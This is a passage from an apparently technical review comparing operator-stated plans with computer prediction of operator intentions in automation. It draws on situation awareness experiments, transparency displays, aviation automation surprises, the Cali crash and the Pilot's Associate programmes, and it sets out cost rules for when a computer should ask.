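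Of the studies in the review, an experiment by Kidwell and colleagues (2012) comes closest to comparing dialogue with prediction. Students supervised several autonomous vehicles. In one condition, the level of automation changed when the participant asked. In the other, it changed automatically with the participant's performance. Participants performed better and were more confident when they gave the command themselves, but their workload was higher. Kidwell and colleagues suggested that making these decisions had kept participants involved and made the system more predictable.

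That explanation is about awareness, but the experiment measured only performance, workload and confidence. Its two conditions also differ from dialogue and prediction. A request for more automation is an order and does not tell the computer which task the person will do next. The automatic version responded to participants' past performance and did not predict their actions. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who should control the automation than about how the computer should learn a person's plans.

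O'Hara and Higgins also cautioned that most of the studies used students with little training and greatly simplified simulations. Professional crews might keep track of the automation better because they know the system well, but they also have many more things to keep track of in a real control room.

### When a computer protects the main task

A computer that uses information about a person can improve their work while leaving them less informed. Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues (2012), in *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System*, tested this with a device that estimated a person's workload from brain and heart sensors. Eight men with no military experience walked a route outdoors while acting as platoon leaders. They kept a running count of the soldiers and civilians reported by radio, ordered squads forward when all were in position, and solved arithmetic problems that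 interrupted them twice a minute.

Participants received an average of 3.8 messages a minute in the easier condition and 8.7 in the harder one. Each participant completed both conditions, with and without help from the device. When the device estimated that their workload was high, it sent low-priority messages as text to a handheld screen instead of playing them over the radio. Participants could read these messages at any time.

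In the harder condition, the device significantly improved the accuracy of participants' counts and of their orders to the squads. They also responded to the arithmetic problems in an average of 3.8 seconds with the device and 8.6 seconds without it, though this difference was not statistically significant. But their average score on three end-of-trial questions about the low-priority text messages fell from 30 percent without the device to zero with it. They had ignored the messages to concentrate on the more important tasks.

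The questions tested what participants knew, which is better than asking them to rate their own awareness. However, three questions are a crude measure, and recording problems left results from only five people. Dorneich and colleagues reported the result as significant (p = 0.04), but with five pairs of scores, an exact version of their two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625. Because of when they were asked, the questions also could not show what participants might have learned by reading the messages later.

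The experiment is only indirect evidence about dialogue and prediction, because the device estimated how busy participants were, not what they planned to do, and no participant told it either. A participant who had asked the device to hold routine messages might have missed just as many, but would have known they were missing something and could have asked for a summary when they had time.

The loss of situation awareness probably depends on what a computer does with its information. Dorneich and colleagues reported that in their earlier work, scheduling messages according to people's readiness to process them had doubled both comprehension and situation awareness. A computer in the sheet metal plant could similarly wait until its operator was less busy to report that it had repaired the press.

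### Showing the operator what the computer is doing

A display can provide some of the automation awareness that silent prediction leaves out. Many designs follow the Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. It divides the information into three levels, which might look like this in the plant:

| Level | What the display explains | Example |
|---|---|---|
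| 1 | The computer's goals and actions | "Repairing the press" |
| 2 | Its reasoning | "The press is expensive to leave idle, and you are probably going to the cutter" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen | "Finished in five minutes, then the drill" |

A simple status indicator would cover only the first level. Covering the second level would let the operator see the prediction and notice if it was wrong. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate displayed the crew's inferred tasks for this purpose.

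*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on displays of this kind, selected from 1,575 papers. About half were in military settings. Overall, the displays seemed to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to workload when people supervised a computer or responded to its proposals. The results varied with the task, the type of automation and how well the information was integrated into the main display. Not every experiment measured all three outcomes. Two earlier reviews, of five experiments each, were less conclusive.

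Later work on ships supports the favourable results. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that showing the system's reasoning affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. The participants were professional navigators, so inexperience is less of a concern than in many of the studies O'Hara and Higgins reviewed.

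The evidence on workload is less consistent in broader research on explainable AI. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) cited studies in which explanations reduced workload, increased it or made little difference. An explanation can save people the effort of working something out, but they also have to read it. The paper also found that more complex explanations went with a higher workload, which suggests grouping details that lead to the same decision. For example, an operator may need to know only that the computer will take "the two presses", not the cost and repair time of each.

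More information can also make people too willing to agree with a computer. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) notes that transparency usually helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice. But some studies found no benefit, and in others a bias towards agreeing led people to make worse decisions. Explaining a prediction could have the same effect. An operator who reads "you are probably going to the cutter" might take it as a recommendation and neglect a more urgent machine.

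None of this research compares dialogue with prediction, because the experiments varied what the computer told people, not how it learned their plans. It does suggest that prediction doesn't have to result in poor automation awareness. People probably need a display most when the work is unfamiliar. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* recommends explicitly showing the computer's reasoning or expected actions when people have a weak mental model of the task. An experienced operator may already know, for example, that the computer always takes the most expensive machine left over.

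### Why the measure can decide the result

An improvement in situation awareness can be difficult to interpret, as *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) shows. In the study, 18 people monitored a simulated self-driving vehicle or drone while up to three other vehicles converged on it. They used camera views, a vest that vibrated to show the direction of each hazard, or both. They rated their awareness with SART and their workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire.

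| Vehicle and interface | Awareness (SART) | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle, cameras only | 21.28 | 4.74 |
| Ground vehicle, vest only | 23.69 | 4.64 |
| Ground vehicle, both | 25.45 | 4.81 |
| Drone, cameras only | 15.98 | 5.44 |
| Drone, vest only | 21.52 | 5.53 |
| Drone, both | 21.52 | 5.79 |

Awareness scores, averaged over the two vehicles, were significantly higher with the vest, whether or not participants also had the cameras. Workload did not differ significantly between the interfaces. These results fit the idea that a better display can improve awareness without requiring more effort.

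But SART adds people's ratings of their understanding and available attention, then subtracts their ratings of how demanding the situation was, so a higher score does not necessarily mean better understanding. For the drone, the score was 5.5 points higher with the vest alone than with the cameras alone. About 3.3 of those points came from lower ratings of demand, and only about 2 from higher ratings of understanding. Across both vehicles, the vest alone did not significantly improve understanding compared with the cameras, although the vest and cameras together did.

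People who gave higher demand ratings also tended to report a higher workload in all six conditions, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.90. The overall awareness score may therefore partly reflect how hard people thought the task was. Participants also reported the number, positions and order of the hazards they had detected, which could have provided a check on their ratings, but Wang and colleagues assessed awareness from the ratings alone.

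Participants in this study did not state plans, and the computer did not predict their actions, so it too provides only indirect evidence about which method to choose. It is mainly relevant to how researchers should compare the two. If stating plans makes the work feel more demanding, that method could score lower on SART even when operators know just as much about the plant.

The researcher could avoid this by pausing the simulation to ask specific questions. "Which machines have failed?" would test process awareness, and "Which machine will the computer repair next?" would test automation awareness. The researcher could also ask operators which machine they will go to next, to check how accurate the computer's information about the operators is.

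## What happens when the computer is wrong about the operator?

A wrong prediction can leave nobody working on a failed machine, or both the operator and the computer working on it. Either way, the computer acts on a prediction that the operator usually cannot see.

### How one wrong prediction unfolds

Suppose the press and the cutter fail within seconds of each other. The computer's model gives an 86 percent chance that the operator has noticed the press failure and predicts that he or she will repair it, so the computer starts on the cutter. The operator has noticed, but the computer repaired the press the last three times it failed, so the operator assumes it will do so again and goes back to adjusting the drill. The press stands idle, and neither plans to repair it.

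The model may then make the error last longer. In the earlier two-machine example, the discriminant score rose with every minute since the failure. With the same weights, a display change of 6 gives an 86 percent probability of detection after two minutes and 99.7 percent after ten. The longer nobody repairs the press, the more strongly the model predicts that the operator will. A better model would treat the operator's absence as evidence against its prediction. If operators who intend to repair the press nearly always reach it within two minutes, five minutes with nobody there means the prediction is probably wrong.

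In the opposite error, the computer predicts that the operator will take the cutter, so it handles the press itself, but the operator also goes to the press. If the press has stopped, the operator wastes only the time spent walking there. The error can do more harm if the press is still running. When the operator slows it to clear a jam, the computer may detect the drop in output and raise the speed again, which may look to the operator like a fault in the press.

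The computer's choice should depend on which error costs more. Let *p* be the probability that the operator will take the press, *G* the cost if nobody does, and *C* the cost if both do. Leaving the press to the operator has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*G*, while taking it has an expected cost of *pC*. The computer should leave the press alone only when

p > G / (G + C)

If a collision wastes 12 seconds and a neglected press stands idle for five minutes, the computer should leave the press to the operator only if *p* exceeds 96 percent. A computer that is 85 percent sure the operator will go should therefore go to the press anyway. But if interference would damage a part and waste half an hour, the threshold drops to 14 percent. This calculation leaves out the value of whatever else the computer could repair in the meantime.

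*What the heck is it doing?*, by Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, distinguishes conflicts over a limited resource, between incompatible goals, and between a person and a machine that have different information. Both errors at the press are of the last kind. The operator and the computer share the goal of keeping the plant running, so giving the computer better goals would not help.

### Why predictions go wrong

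Some errors occur because the operator missed an event. A model that works from the display predicts that an operator watching the screen is as likely to notice an event as one on the telephone with their back to it. Other errors occur because the operator is unlike the people whose data the designer used. If nine operators in ten always go to the press first and the tenth always goes to the cutter, a model that always predicts the press is right 90 percent of the time across the group but wrong every time for the tenth operator.

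Operators may also change how they work under stress. Aeronautica Civil's *Cali Accident Report* (1996), the Colombian aviation authority's investigation of an airliner crash, cites research showing that people under stress tend to narrow their attention to a few central things. An operator who normally checks every machine might spend a crisis trying to restart just one. A model built from data on calm shifts would predict that the operator had noticed failures in the other machines, even though the operator never checked them.

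An emergency can also take the model outside its data, where its predictions may be the most confident. Suppose a fire in the two-machine example produces a display change of 15, and four minutes pass. The score of 14 gives a probability of detection above 99.99 percent. But 14 is four standard deviations above the average even for detected failures, so only about one detected failure in 30,000 should score that high. Bayes' rule compares the two groups only with each other, so it cannot show that the event belongs to neither. A designer could add a separate check for scores that are rare in both groups.

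Finally, operators respond to the computer, and a model that keeps learning responds to them. Suppose the operator and the computer both go to the press and collide. Next time, the operator goes to the cutter to avoid the computer, but the computer has learned that the operator goes to the press, so it also goes to the cutter and they collide again. If both switch after each collision, they can keep colliding indefinitely, like two people who step the same way in a corridor. If only one of them adapts, the problem ends after the first collision. A model that learns slowly can therefore work better than one that learns as fast as the operator, although it will take longer to adjust to a lasting change in the operator's habits.

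### How a small change can spoil a model

*Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) showed how easily a model can stop fitting. Participants had eight minutes to collect 22 objects from a building using simulated robots. They sent each robot to an object, helped it pick the object up by finding a city on a map, and directed it out. Their score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end.

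In the first experiment, 16 people controlled teams of two to eight robots. Crandall and colleagues used the eight-robot results to build a simulation of how a robot's situation changed while the operator dealt with it and while the operator left it alone, how long the operator took to choose the next robot, and which one they chose. They then searched for a better order for attending to the robots. The simulation predicted that operators who followed this order would score nearly three points more.

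In the second experiment, twelve people each used three versions of the interface. In one, they chose the robots themselves. In another, they still chose, but the computer highlighted the robots it recommended. In the third, they pressed a "Next" button and the computer chose for them.

The initial prediction for the automatic version was wrong, largely because a computer upgrade had made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the average map search from 20 seconds to 15. After the researchers put the new search times into the model, it still predicted too many collected objects and less than half as many lost robots as they observed. Participants were spending 1.6 seconds longer on each robot than people in the first experiment. The researchers attributed this partly to the "Next" button, since someone who has not chosen a robot may need time to work out what it is doing.

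When the model also included this delay, its predictions fell within the experiment's margin of error. The delay helps to explain what went wrong, but the researchers could correct for it only after watching people use the system, and a designer would need to know about it in advance. The experiment shows that people can change their behaviour as soon as a computer starts using a model of it. It does not show how far the accuracy of a model like Revesman's would fall, because the model it tested predicted the performance of a whole team of robots.

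Crandall and colleagues concluded that such models should be used to guide operators, not dictate to them. The scores give this advice little support. They did not differ significantly between the three versions (p = 0.609), although with 12 participants the experiment could have missed a real difference. Participants also reported a lower workload when the computer chose, but eight of the 12 liked that version least, and eight preferred the recommendations. Some said the highlighting had drawn their attention to robots they would otherwise have missed.

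The best argument for guidance is that it limits the damage from a bad model. Operators followed about 60 percent of the highlighted recommendations, while 50 percent of their choices matched the model when they saw no recommendations, so they could ignore the model when it seemed wrong. An automatic system needs a model that is right about every operator, but the researchers' calculations suggested that people much faster or slower than average at the map search should attend to the robots in a different order.

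### Why the operator may not see the error

If the computer leaves the press and goes to the saw without showing its prediction, the operator cannot tell whether it predicted their next move correctly, predicted it wrongly, or malfunctioned.

Research on automation surprises in aviation suggests that silent prediction is a serious handicap. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) describes three conditions that typically lead to surprises: the automation acts without a command immediately beforehand, the user's mental model has gaps, and the automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing. Silent prediction meets the first condition by design, and often the third.

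In a simulator flight that Rushby analysed, one small adjustment made the autopilot do something the captain didn't intend. The captain had set it to climb to 5,000 feet and level off. As the aircraft approached that height, the autopilot automatically switched to a mode for levelling off smoothly, which also disarmed the setting that would stop the climb. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This cancelled the levelling-off mode, and the aircraft kept climbing. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The only sign that the autopilot had become vulnerable to this error was that one small window on the display had gone blank. This was one of five altitude deviations that NASA researchers observed when 22 crews flew two-hour missions in simulators.

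Pizziol and colleagues describe a similar case with an uncrewed helicopter. It was flying to its first waypoint when rain began, and a safety pilot took manual control to land it. On the way down, the pilot happened to fly over the waypoint. The software recorded the waypoint as reached and moved to the next phase of the plan, but the operators' procedure did not advance because the helicopter was under manual control. When the rain stopped and the pilot switched the automation back on, the helicopter headed for the second waypoint. The operators had expected it to go to the first and began to panic. About a dozen other people were monitoring the test, but none worked out what had happened. The software had counted an accidental movement as progress through the plan, and any computer that infers intentions from actions risks making the same mistake.

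De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three automation surprises a year. Fewer than 10 percent of these put the aircraft in an undesired state, and a pilot could expect one serious enough to report every one to three years. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex control modes and during duty periods of over eight hours.

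De Boer and Dekker used the same survey to study how pilots discovered their most recent surprise. In 89 percent of cases the pilot noticed it without help, while an alerting system caught 7 percent and the other pilot 5 percent. These figures cover only the surprises that someone discovered, since pilots can't report the rest. This limitation matters for prediction because an operator who assumes that the computer is repairing the press will not be surprised until they look at it.

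Pilots named a system malfunction as a cause of 63 percent of the surprises. De Boer and Dekker thought that most of these pilots had misunderstood a system that was working properly, since aircraft systems rarely fail, but they could not check this from the survey. They also played down excessive trust because it made up only 12 percent of the answers. However, pilots could give several causes, and 38 of the 180 who described a surprise (21 percent) mentioned excessive trust or complacency.

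Experience may not fill the gaps in a pilot's mental model of the automation. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five cases of unexpected behaviour by aircraft automation. Between 19 and 86 percent gave a complete and correct explanation, depending on the case, and their performance was unrelated to their flight experience. This is compatible with the Dutch finding that experienced pilots have fewer surprises, because a pilot can learn to avoid a confusing situation without learning what causes it.

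*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a joint group of US regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots, found that investigators had cited errors in selecting modes in 27 percent of the accidents reviewed. Observations of routine flights showed that calling out and cross-checking each mode did not fully protect crews from confusion. The crews who avoided it had anticipated what the automation would do, using more knowledge and more thorough briefings than their procedures required.

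These aircraft systems followed fixed rules that pilots could study in advance and did not predict what the pilot would do, yet they still surprised pilots. A computer that uses an operator model is probably harder to anticipate, because the operator has to work out both what it predicts about them and what it does with the prediction.

### Would perfect prediction be enough?

A natural response is to build a more accurate model. Funk and Miller (2001), in *User Acceptance and Plan Recognition*, argued that even a perfect one might not win an operator's trust. They had worked on systems that inferred the intentions of combat pilots, and they described a relation between three things:

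- **Adaptiveness** is how well the system fits its behaviour to the situation.
- **Workload** is the effort people spend managing it.
- **Unpredictability** is the system's tendency to do things in ways that the user did not expect or want, even if those ways are technically correct.

According to Funk and Miller, a system can reach a given level of adaptiveness by adding to the operator's workload, by being less predictable, or by some mixture of the two. Operators who tell the computer about every change of plan have more work but fewer surprises than those who leave it to infer the changes. Funk and Miller concluded that a system in complex situations probably cannot both reduce workload and be perfectly predictable.

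Their example of the trust problem is a car's navigation system. You mention to someone that you need milk, and the system tells you to turn right. It may have correctly inferred that you now want to stop at a shop, or it may be giving you a bad route home. The instruction is the same in both cases, so even a correct inference doesn't reassure you. They compared such a system to a "strong but silent" human partner, a role that research on aircraft crews had found to be harmful.

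Funk and Miller "posited" the three-way relation but did not measure it, and they illustrated it with a conceptual diagram that has no data. To test it, researchers would have to hold adaptiveness constant, vary how much the operator tells the computer, and measure workload and unpredictability separately. If the relation holds, unpredictability should rise as workload falls. In the robot experiment by Crandall and colleagues, operators had a lower workload when the computer chose for them but took longer to understand each robot's situation. This fits the idea, but the researchers did not measure unpredictability or hold adaptiveness constant.

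The relation may also depend on the interface. In research on transparency, displays that explained a system's behaviour generally improved situation awareness without adding to workload. If such a display also makes the computer easier to predict, the designer has reduced unpredictability with little added workload. The proposal is therefore more plausible as a description of a designer's choices with a given interface than as a law about all interfaces.

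Evidence on the trust argument is mixed. In realistic simulations, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate significantly reduced helicopter crews' workload and was acceptably usable, even though it sometimes misjudged their intentions and they had to correct it "now and then". Funk and Miller thought that displaying the inferred tasks might have helped. This suggests that crews can accept imperfect inference, but it does not show that they would reject a system that inferred their intentions perfectly without displaying them.

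Aviation surveys also suggest that people can trust automation they do not fully understand. Of the pilots who described a surprise to De Boer and Dekker, 59 percent reported no change in their trust, and only 9 percent put their loss of trust in the upper half of the scale. Pilots may even trust automation too much. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that pilots had been overconfident in automated systems in roughly a quarter of the accidents it reviewed. Funk and Miller worried that operators would reject a silent system that was right, but it may be just as dangerous if they accept one that is usually right and stop checking it.

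### When a stated plan is wrong

Dialogue does not remove the risk of misunderstanding. On December 20, 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 was descending at night towards Cali, Colombia, through a valley between high mountains. The Boeing 757 was about two hours late, and its crew accepted the controller's offer of a more direct approach to the runway, which left them little time to prepare.

The approach chart identified Rozo, a radio beacon close to the runway, as "R". One of the pilots entered R into the flight management computer, which listed 12 beacons in order of distance. The pilot selected the nearest, expecting it to be Rozo, but it was Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, about 132 miles east-northeast of Cali.

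Rozo was not on the list. Colombia had given the Rozo and Romeo beacons the same identifier, R, but the navigation database could not hold duplicates. Aeronautica Civil established that the database's supplier had assigned the letter to Romeo because it was near Bogotá, the larger city. Neither pilot knew that Rozo could be called up only by typing its full name.

The autopilot turned the aircraft left, away from the valley, and flew east for about a minute, still descending. The first officer asked where they were, and the captain did not know. The pilots turned back towards the runway, but a mountain was now in the way. According to *Boeing 757-223*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the ground warning sounded only 13 seconds before impact. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died.

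The entry was a command to the autopilot, not a statement of what the pilots themselves would do, so it is not a pure example of dialogue-based communication. But the same misunderstanding could arise in the sheet metal plant if an operator entered "4" for the press when the computer listed the saw as number 4. In both cases, the computer correctly processes a valid message that does not mean what the operator intended.

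Although the database contributed to the accident, investigators attributed it mainly to the crew's decisions, including continuing the descent when they did not know where they were. The airline required pilots to verify a new course and get the other pilot's approval before executing it, and this crew did neither. When investigators reproduced the entry in a simulator, the map showed a dashed line pointing east-northeast, which turned solid magenta when they executed the command. The crew's map therefore showed how the computer had interpreted their entry, but they were too busy to check it.

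A few minutes earlier, a spoken check had also failed to catch a misunderstanding. The controller cleared the flight to Cali and asked for a report at Tulua, a beacon on the way. The captain read this back as "cleared direct to Cali" and asked whether it was correct, and the controller said, "Affirmative." The captain then entered a direct course to Cali, which removed Tulua from the map. The crew later lost time looking for the beacon, which was by then behind them. Repeating a message can catch a wrong word but may not reveal that two people understand the words differently.

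Such errors happen on other flights too. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that pilots still made errors in programming flight computers despite better training. Crews also tended to cut their cross-checks short when they were busy. Operators are therefore most likely to leave a wrong message uncorrected when they are busy, which is also when an operator model is most likely to be in a situation its data doesn't cover.

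### Finding and correcting the two kinds of error

| Error | First sign of it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| The computer wrongly leaves a machine to the operator | The machine stays idle | Someone checks the machine, or the computer stops waiting |
| The computer wrongly goes to the operator's machine | The two meet, or the machine responds strangely | One of them withdraws |
| The computer misinterprets a message | Its plan differs from the operator's intention | The operator sends a new message |
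| The operator changes plan without a message | The operator goes somewhere unexpected | The operator sends a new message, or the computer discards the old one |

An operator who has stated a plan knows what they meant and what they entered, so they have the information to find a mistake if the computer displays its interpretation. At Cali, a glance at the map could have been enough to reveal the mistake. When the computer predicts the operator's actions instead, the operator knows only what they intend to do and can't find a mistake without knowing the prediction. The usual remedy is for the computer to display its prediction or ask for confirmation.

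The computer, on the other hand, can more easily detect its own wrong predictions. If it predicts that the operator will be at the cutter and sensors show the operator at the press, it can detect the mismatch at once. It can't check a message in a similar way unless it can also estimate what the operator is likely to want. The flight computer at Cali had no operator model that could flag a sharp turn away from the destination as an unlikely request.

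The two kinds of error also differ in how long a correction lasts. An operator can correct a stated plan with one message. If the model predicts wrongly and the operator goes to the press anyway, that corrects only the one episode. The model will make the same error when the circumstances recur, unless it learns from the episode or a designer changes it. Messages can cause repeated errors too, since any pilot who entered R while flying to Cali would have had the same problem. But that fault was in a name, which is easier to find and change than a flaw in a statistical model.

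A computer can check whether its model of the operator still fits by counting wrong predictions. Suppose its predictions are normally right 85 percent of the time, or an average of three errors in 20 decisions. If it raises an alarm at seven or more errors in 20, only about 2 percent of such sets will trigger the alarm by chance. If accuracy falls to 60 percent, 75 percent of them will trigger it. This works only for decisions in which the computer can observe the operator's own choice. If the computer predicts that the operator will go to the cutter and takes the press itself, an operator who had meant to use the press may go to the cutter instead, and the computer may count its prediction as correct.

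Counting errors is useful for slow changes, such as a new operator or a habit that develops over weeks. It helps little in an emergency, which may be over before the operator has made 20 decisions. The crew at Cali had less than three minutes between first asking where they were and hitting the mountain.

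## Can a system both predict and ask?

Because predictions and messages tend to fail for different reasons, a designer can use each method to make up for weaknesses in the other.

### Four ways to combine them

The baseline is the earlier example of routine and unusual work, in which each error lost 60 seconds and each message took 6. Prediction alone lost an average of 9 seconds per decision, and asking every time lost 6.

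The computer can display each prediction so that the operator can correct it. Before setting off, it might show "You: cutter. Computer: press." The operator then doesn't have to send a message when the prediction is right, and can more easily see why the computer acts as it does. But the operator still has to check the display. If a glance takes one second and the operator catches 80 percent of the errors, correcting each with a six-second message, the average loss falls to 3.5 seconds. A busy operator who catches only 30 percent loses 7.6 seconds on average, which is worse than answering a question every time. The computer also can't tell whether an operator who doesn't respond has agreed or hasn't looked.

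If the computer asks only when it is unsure, the operator doesn't have to check every prediction. In the same example, asking about only the unusual decisions cut the average loss to 3.6 seconds. The remaining loss comes mainly from errors the model makes with confidence. If the model is wrongly confident about half of the unusual decisions, the computer doesn't ask about them, and the average loss rises to 6.3 seconds. In the earlier example of a fire, the model put the chance that the operator had noticed at over 99.99 percent, so the computer would never have asked.

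The operator can also state a goal and leave the computer to predict the details, as when calling a play. This works well when the goal depends on something the computer can't observe, such as a cancelled order, and the details follow from the state of the plant. Suppose stating a goal takes 12 seconds and raises the model's accuracy to 95 percent for the next ten decisions. The average loss is then 4.2 seconds per decision. But if the goal changes and the operator forgets to report it, the computer may get one detail after another wrong.

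Finally, the computer can predict routine work but require the operator to state the plan before any serious action. Suppose the model is right 95 percent of the time, but one decision in 50 can ruin a batch and waste an hour. Prediction alone loses an average of 6.5 seconds per decision, more than half of it from those rare cases. Requiring a six-second statement for them cuts the average to 3.1 seconds, assuming the statements are right. Small errors in routine work remain, and the designer has to identify the serious actions in advance. That can be difficult because the same action, such as restarting the press, is usually routine but becomes serious when someone is reaching into the machine.

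### The Pilot's Associate

Two American military programmes show how designers moved from inferring intentions towards a combined system. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the US Air Force ran the Pilot's Associate from 1986 through 1992, according to *A UAV Pilot's Associate* (Cox, 2009). It was a set of cooperating expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. *Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes two subsystems that assessed the aircraft and its surroundings, two that planned tactics and the mission, and an interface that connected them to the pilot.

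The interface chose what to display according to the pilot's active plans. A plan became active when the system inferred it from the pilot's actions or when the pilot accepted one the system proposed. Rouse and Hammer, in *Assessing the Impact of Modeling Limits on Intelligent Systems*, considered these plan-based displays much harder to validate than displays triggered by events such as a compressor stall. An event rule was usually a short piece of code that a developer could easily correct, but a bad plan-based display could result from the system misreading the pilot's actions or from linking the right plan to the wrong information. The developers also modified and restructured much of the knowledge they had collected from experts, and rarely asked the experts whether the changes were suitable.

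The programme's developers had tried to keep the pilot in control. They began with ten commandments for the system's behaviour. *Rules of Etiquette* (Miller, 2000) reports a two-part summary of them: the pilot was always in charge, and controlling the associate had to take less effort than the associate saved.

Even so, Funk and Miller later wrote that the developers had, "to some extent", made the Pilot's Associate too autonomous. They thought a system should not adapt based on inferred plans alone, and that pilots should be able to state their intentions and see the system respond. This was a judgement in hindsight and did not come from a trial that varied the system's autonomy.

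### The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

The US Army then spent $80 million over five years on a similar assistant for a two-person attack and scout helicopter. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) described how it tracked the crew's intentions. Before takeoff, the developers represented the mission as a network of tasks, each with conditions that started and ended it. In flight, events and the pilots' actions met these conditions, so the system could keep a list of current and expected tasks.

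The sensors would miss some events. If soldiers on the ground fired rifles at the helicopter, for example, the system might detect only that the pilots were manoeuvring evasively, turning their weapons and using the radio. It compared this pattern with stored templates and could infer that the crew was responding to an attack. It then rearranged the cockpit displays, perhaps replacing navigation symbols with threats and zooming in on the map.

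The main addition was a display of the inferred tasks. Four small buttons on each pilot's instrument panel showed the current phase of the mission and the most important task for the pilot, the copilot and the associate. If an inference was wrong, the pilot could press its button to override it and select another. The crew therefore only had to send a message to correct an inference.

Four two-pilot crews tested the system in a full-mission simulator in February and March 1998. Over two weeks of preparation, the average pilot spent 13.9 hours in classroom lessons and another 10.8 practising in the simulator. Each crew flew 14 short scenarios, half with the associate and half without. They then flew four missions of 60 to 90 minutes, two in each condition, and the researchers varied which condition came first. The helicopter had the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment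 in both conditions, so "unaided" crews lacked only the associate.

Pilots rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index at 46 points with the associate and 57 without it, a statistically significant difference. They reported less mental and physical demand, less time pressure and less effort, but rated their own performance about the same. The baseline without the associate was already advanced equipment, which *Subjective Measurement Assessment in a Full Mission Scout-Attack Helicopter Simulation* (Heers and Casper, 1998) found, in another simulation for the programme, reduced workload compared with a more basic set.

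The pilots rated the four parts of the task display between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness, with an average of 4.25, where 4 meant "of considerable use". They said the system frequently recognised when they were responding to a threat, but sometimes treated them as responding to one when they meant to fly on. They also had to correct its choices of displays "now and then". All eight could have switched off any of the automatic display functions, but left them all on throughout the full missions.

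The trial does not show how much the task display contributed to these results. Every flight with the associate included the display, and the associate also planned routes, assessed threats and rearranged screens. To isolate the display's effect, the researchers would have needed flights with the associate but no display. A display that pilots could read but not change would also have helped separate the benefit of seeing the associate's inferences from the benefit of correcting them.

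The result may also not apply to the sheet metal plant for two other reasons. The simulation tested inferring only one task, the response to a threat, and the researchers hadn't implemented the function that would have divided tasks between the crew and the computer. A wrong inference gave the crew an unsuitable display, which they could usually correct in a moment, but in a system that shares the work it can leave a machine unattended.

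### When is a question worth asking?

A computer that asks selectively needs a rule for choosing its questions. It should ask when the expected loss that an answer would prevent is greater than the cost of the interruption:

L₀ − L₁ > k

L₀ is the expected loss if the computer acts on its prediction, L₁ is the expected loss if it asks before acting, and k is the loss from interrupting the operator. If two machines have failed and the operator's answer is reliable, L₁ is zero and L₀ is (1 − p)C, where p is the probability that this prediction is right and C is the loss from an error. This is the earlier break-even formula applied to one decision at a time. If an error wastes 60 seconds and a question takes 6, the computer should ask whenever p is below 90 percent.

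Questions are less useful if the answers are unreliable. Suppose the operator replies 90 percent of the time, and the computer receives the right answer in 90 percent of those replies. The computer should then ask only when p is below about 79 percent, because the question might take six seconds without improving its choice.

Uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ask. Suppose the operator is equally likely to go to the press or the cutter, and the computer earns 10 points for repairing the other machine but nothing if both go to the same one. Guessing earns an average of 5 points and knowing the operator's choice would earn 10, so an answer is worth 5 points. Now suppose a drill worth 9 points has also failed. The operator's choice is just as uncertain, but the computer can go straight to the drill, so an answer is worth only one point. A rule based only on confidence would treat both cases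 the same, whether a plant computer or a software agent uses it to decide when to ask.

The time lost to an interruption also varies. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, reviewed research showing that poorly handled interruptions can increase errors and stress and lead to worse decisions. If an emergency raises the time lost from 6 seconds to 20, the computer should ask only when its prediction has less than a 67 percent chance of being right. To apply this rule, it has to estimate how busy the operator is. One model that Feigh and colleagues cited predicted how interruptible people were from a task description and physiological measurements, and its predictions matched people's own reports 78 percent of the time.

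A busy operator may not have a plan to report yet. Feigh and colleagues cite Tulga and Sheridan's finding that people do not plan ahead when they are very busy. Asking such an operator "Where are you going next?" may force them to make a plan, which takes more effort than reporting one. The computer may do better to wait a few seconds and watch which way the operator walks.

### How CommPlan decides whether to speak

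A *Markov decision process* is a mathematical way to plan a series of actions. It describes a task as a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each possible next state, and a reward for every step. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so a program doesn't have to consider earlier steps. The program searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total reward.

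In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, the program cannot observe the full state. For instance, a robot may see where a person is standing but not where they intend to go. The program therefore keeps a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possibility, and updates it using Bayes' rule.

Suppose a robot believes there is a 60 percent chance that a person will go to the press and a 40 percent chance that they will go to the cutter. It asks, and receives the answer "press". If the answers it receives are right 90 percent of the time, the probability of the press rises to

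(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 93 percent

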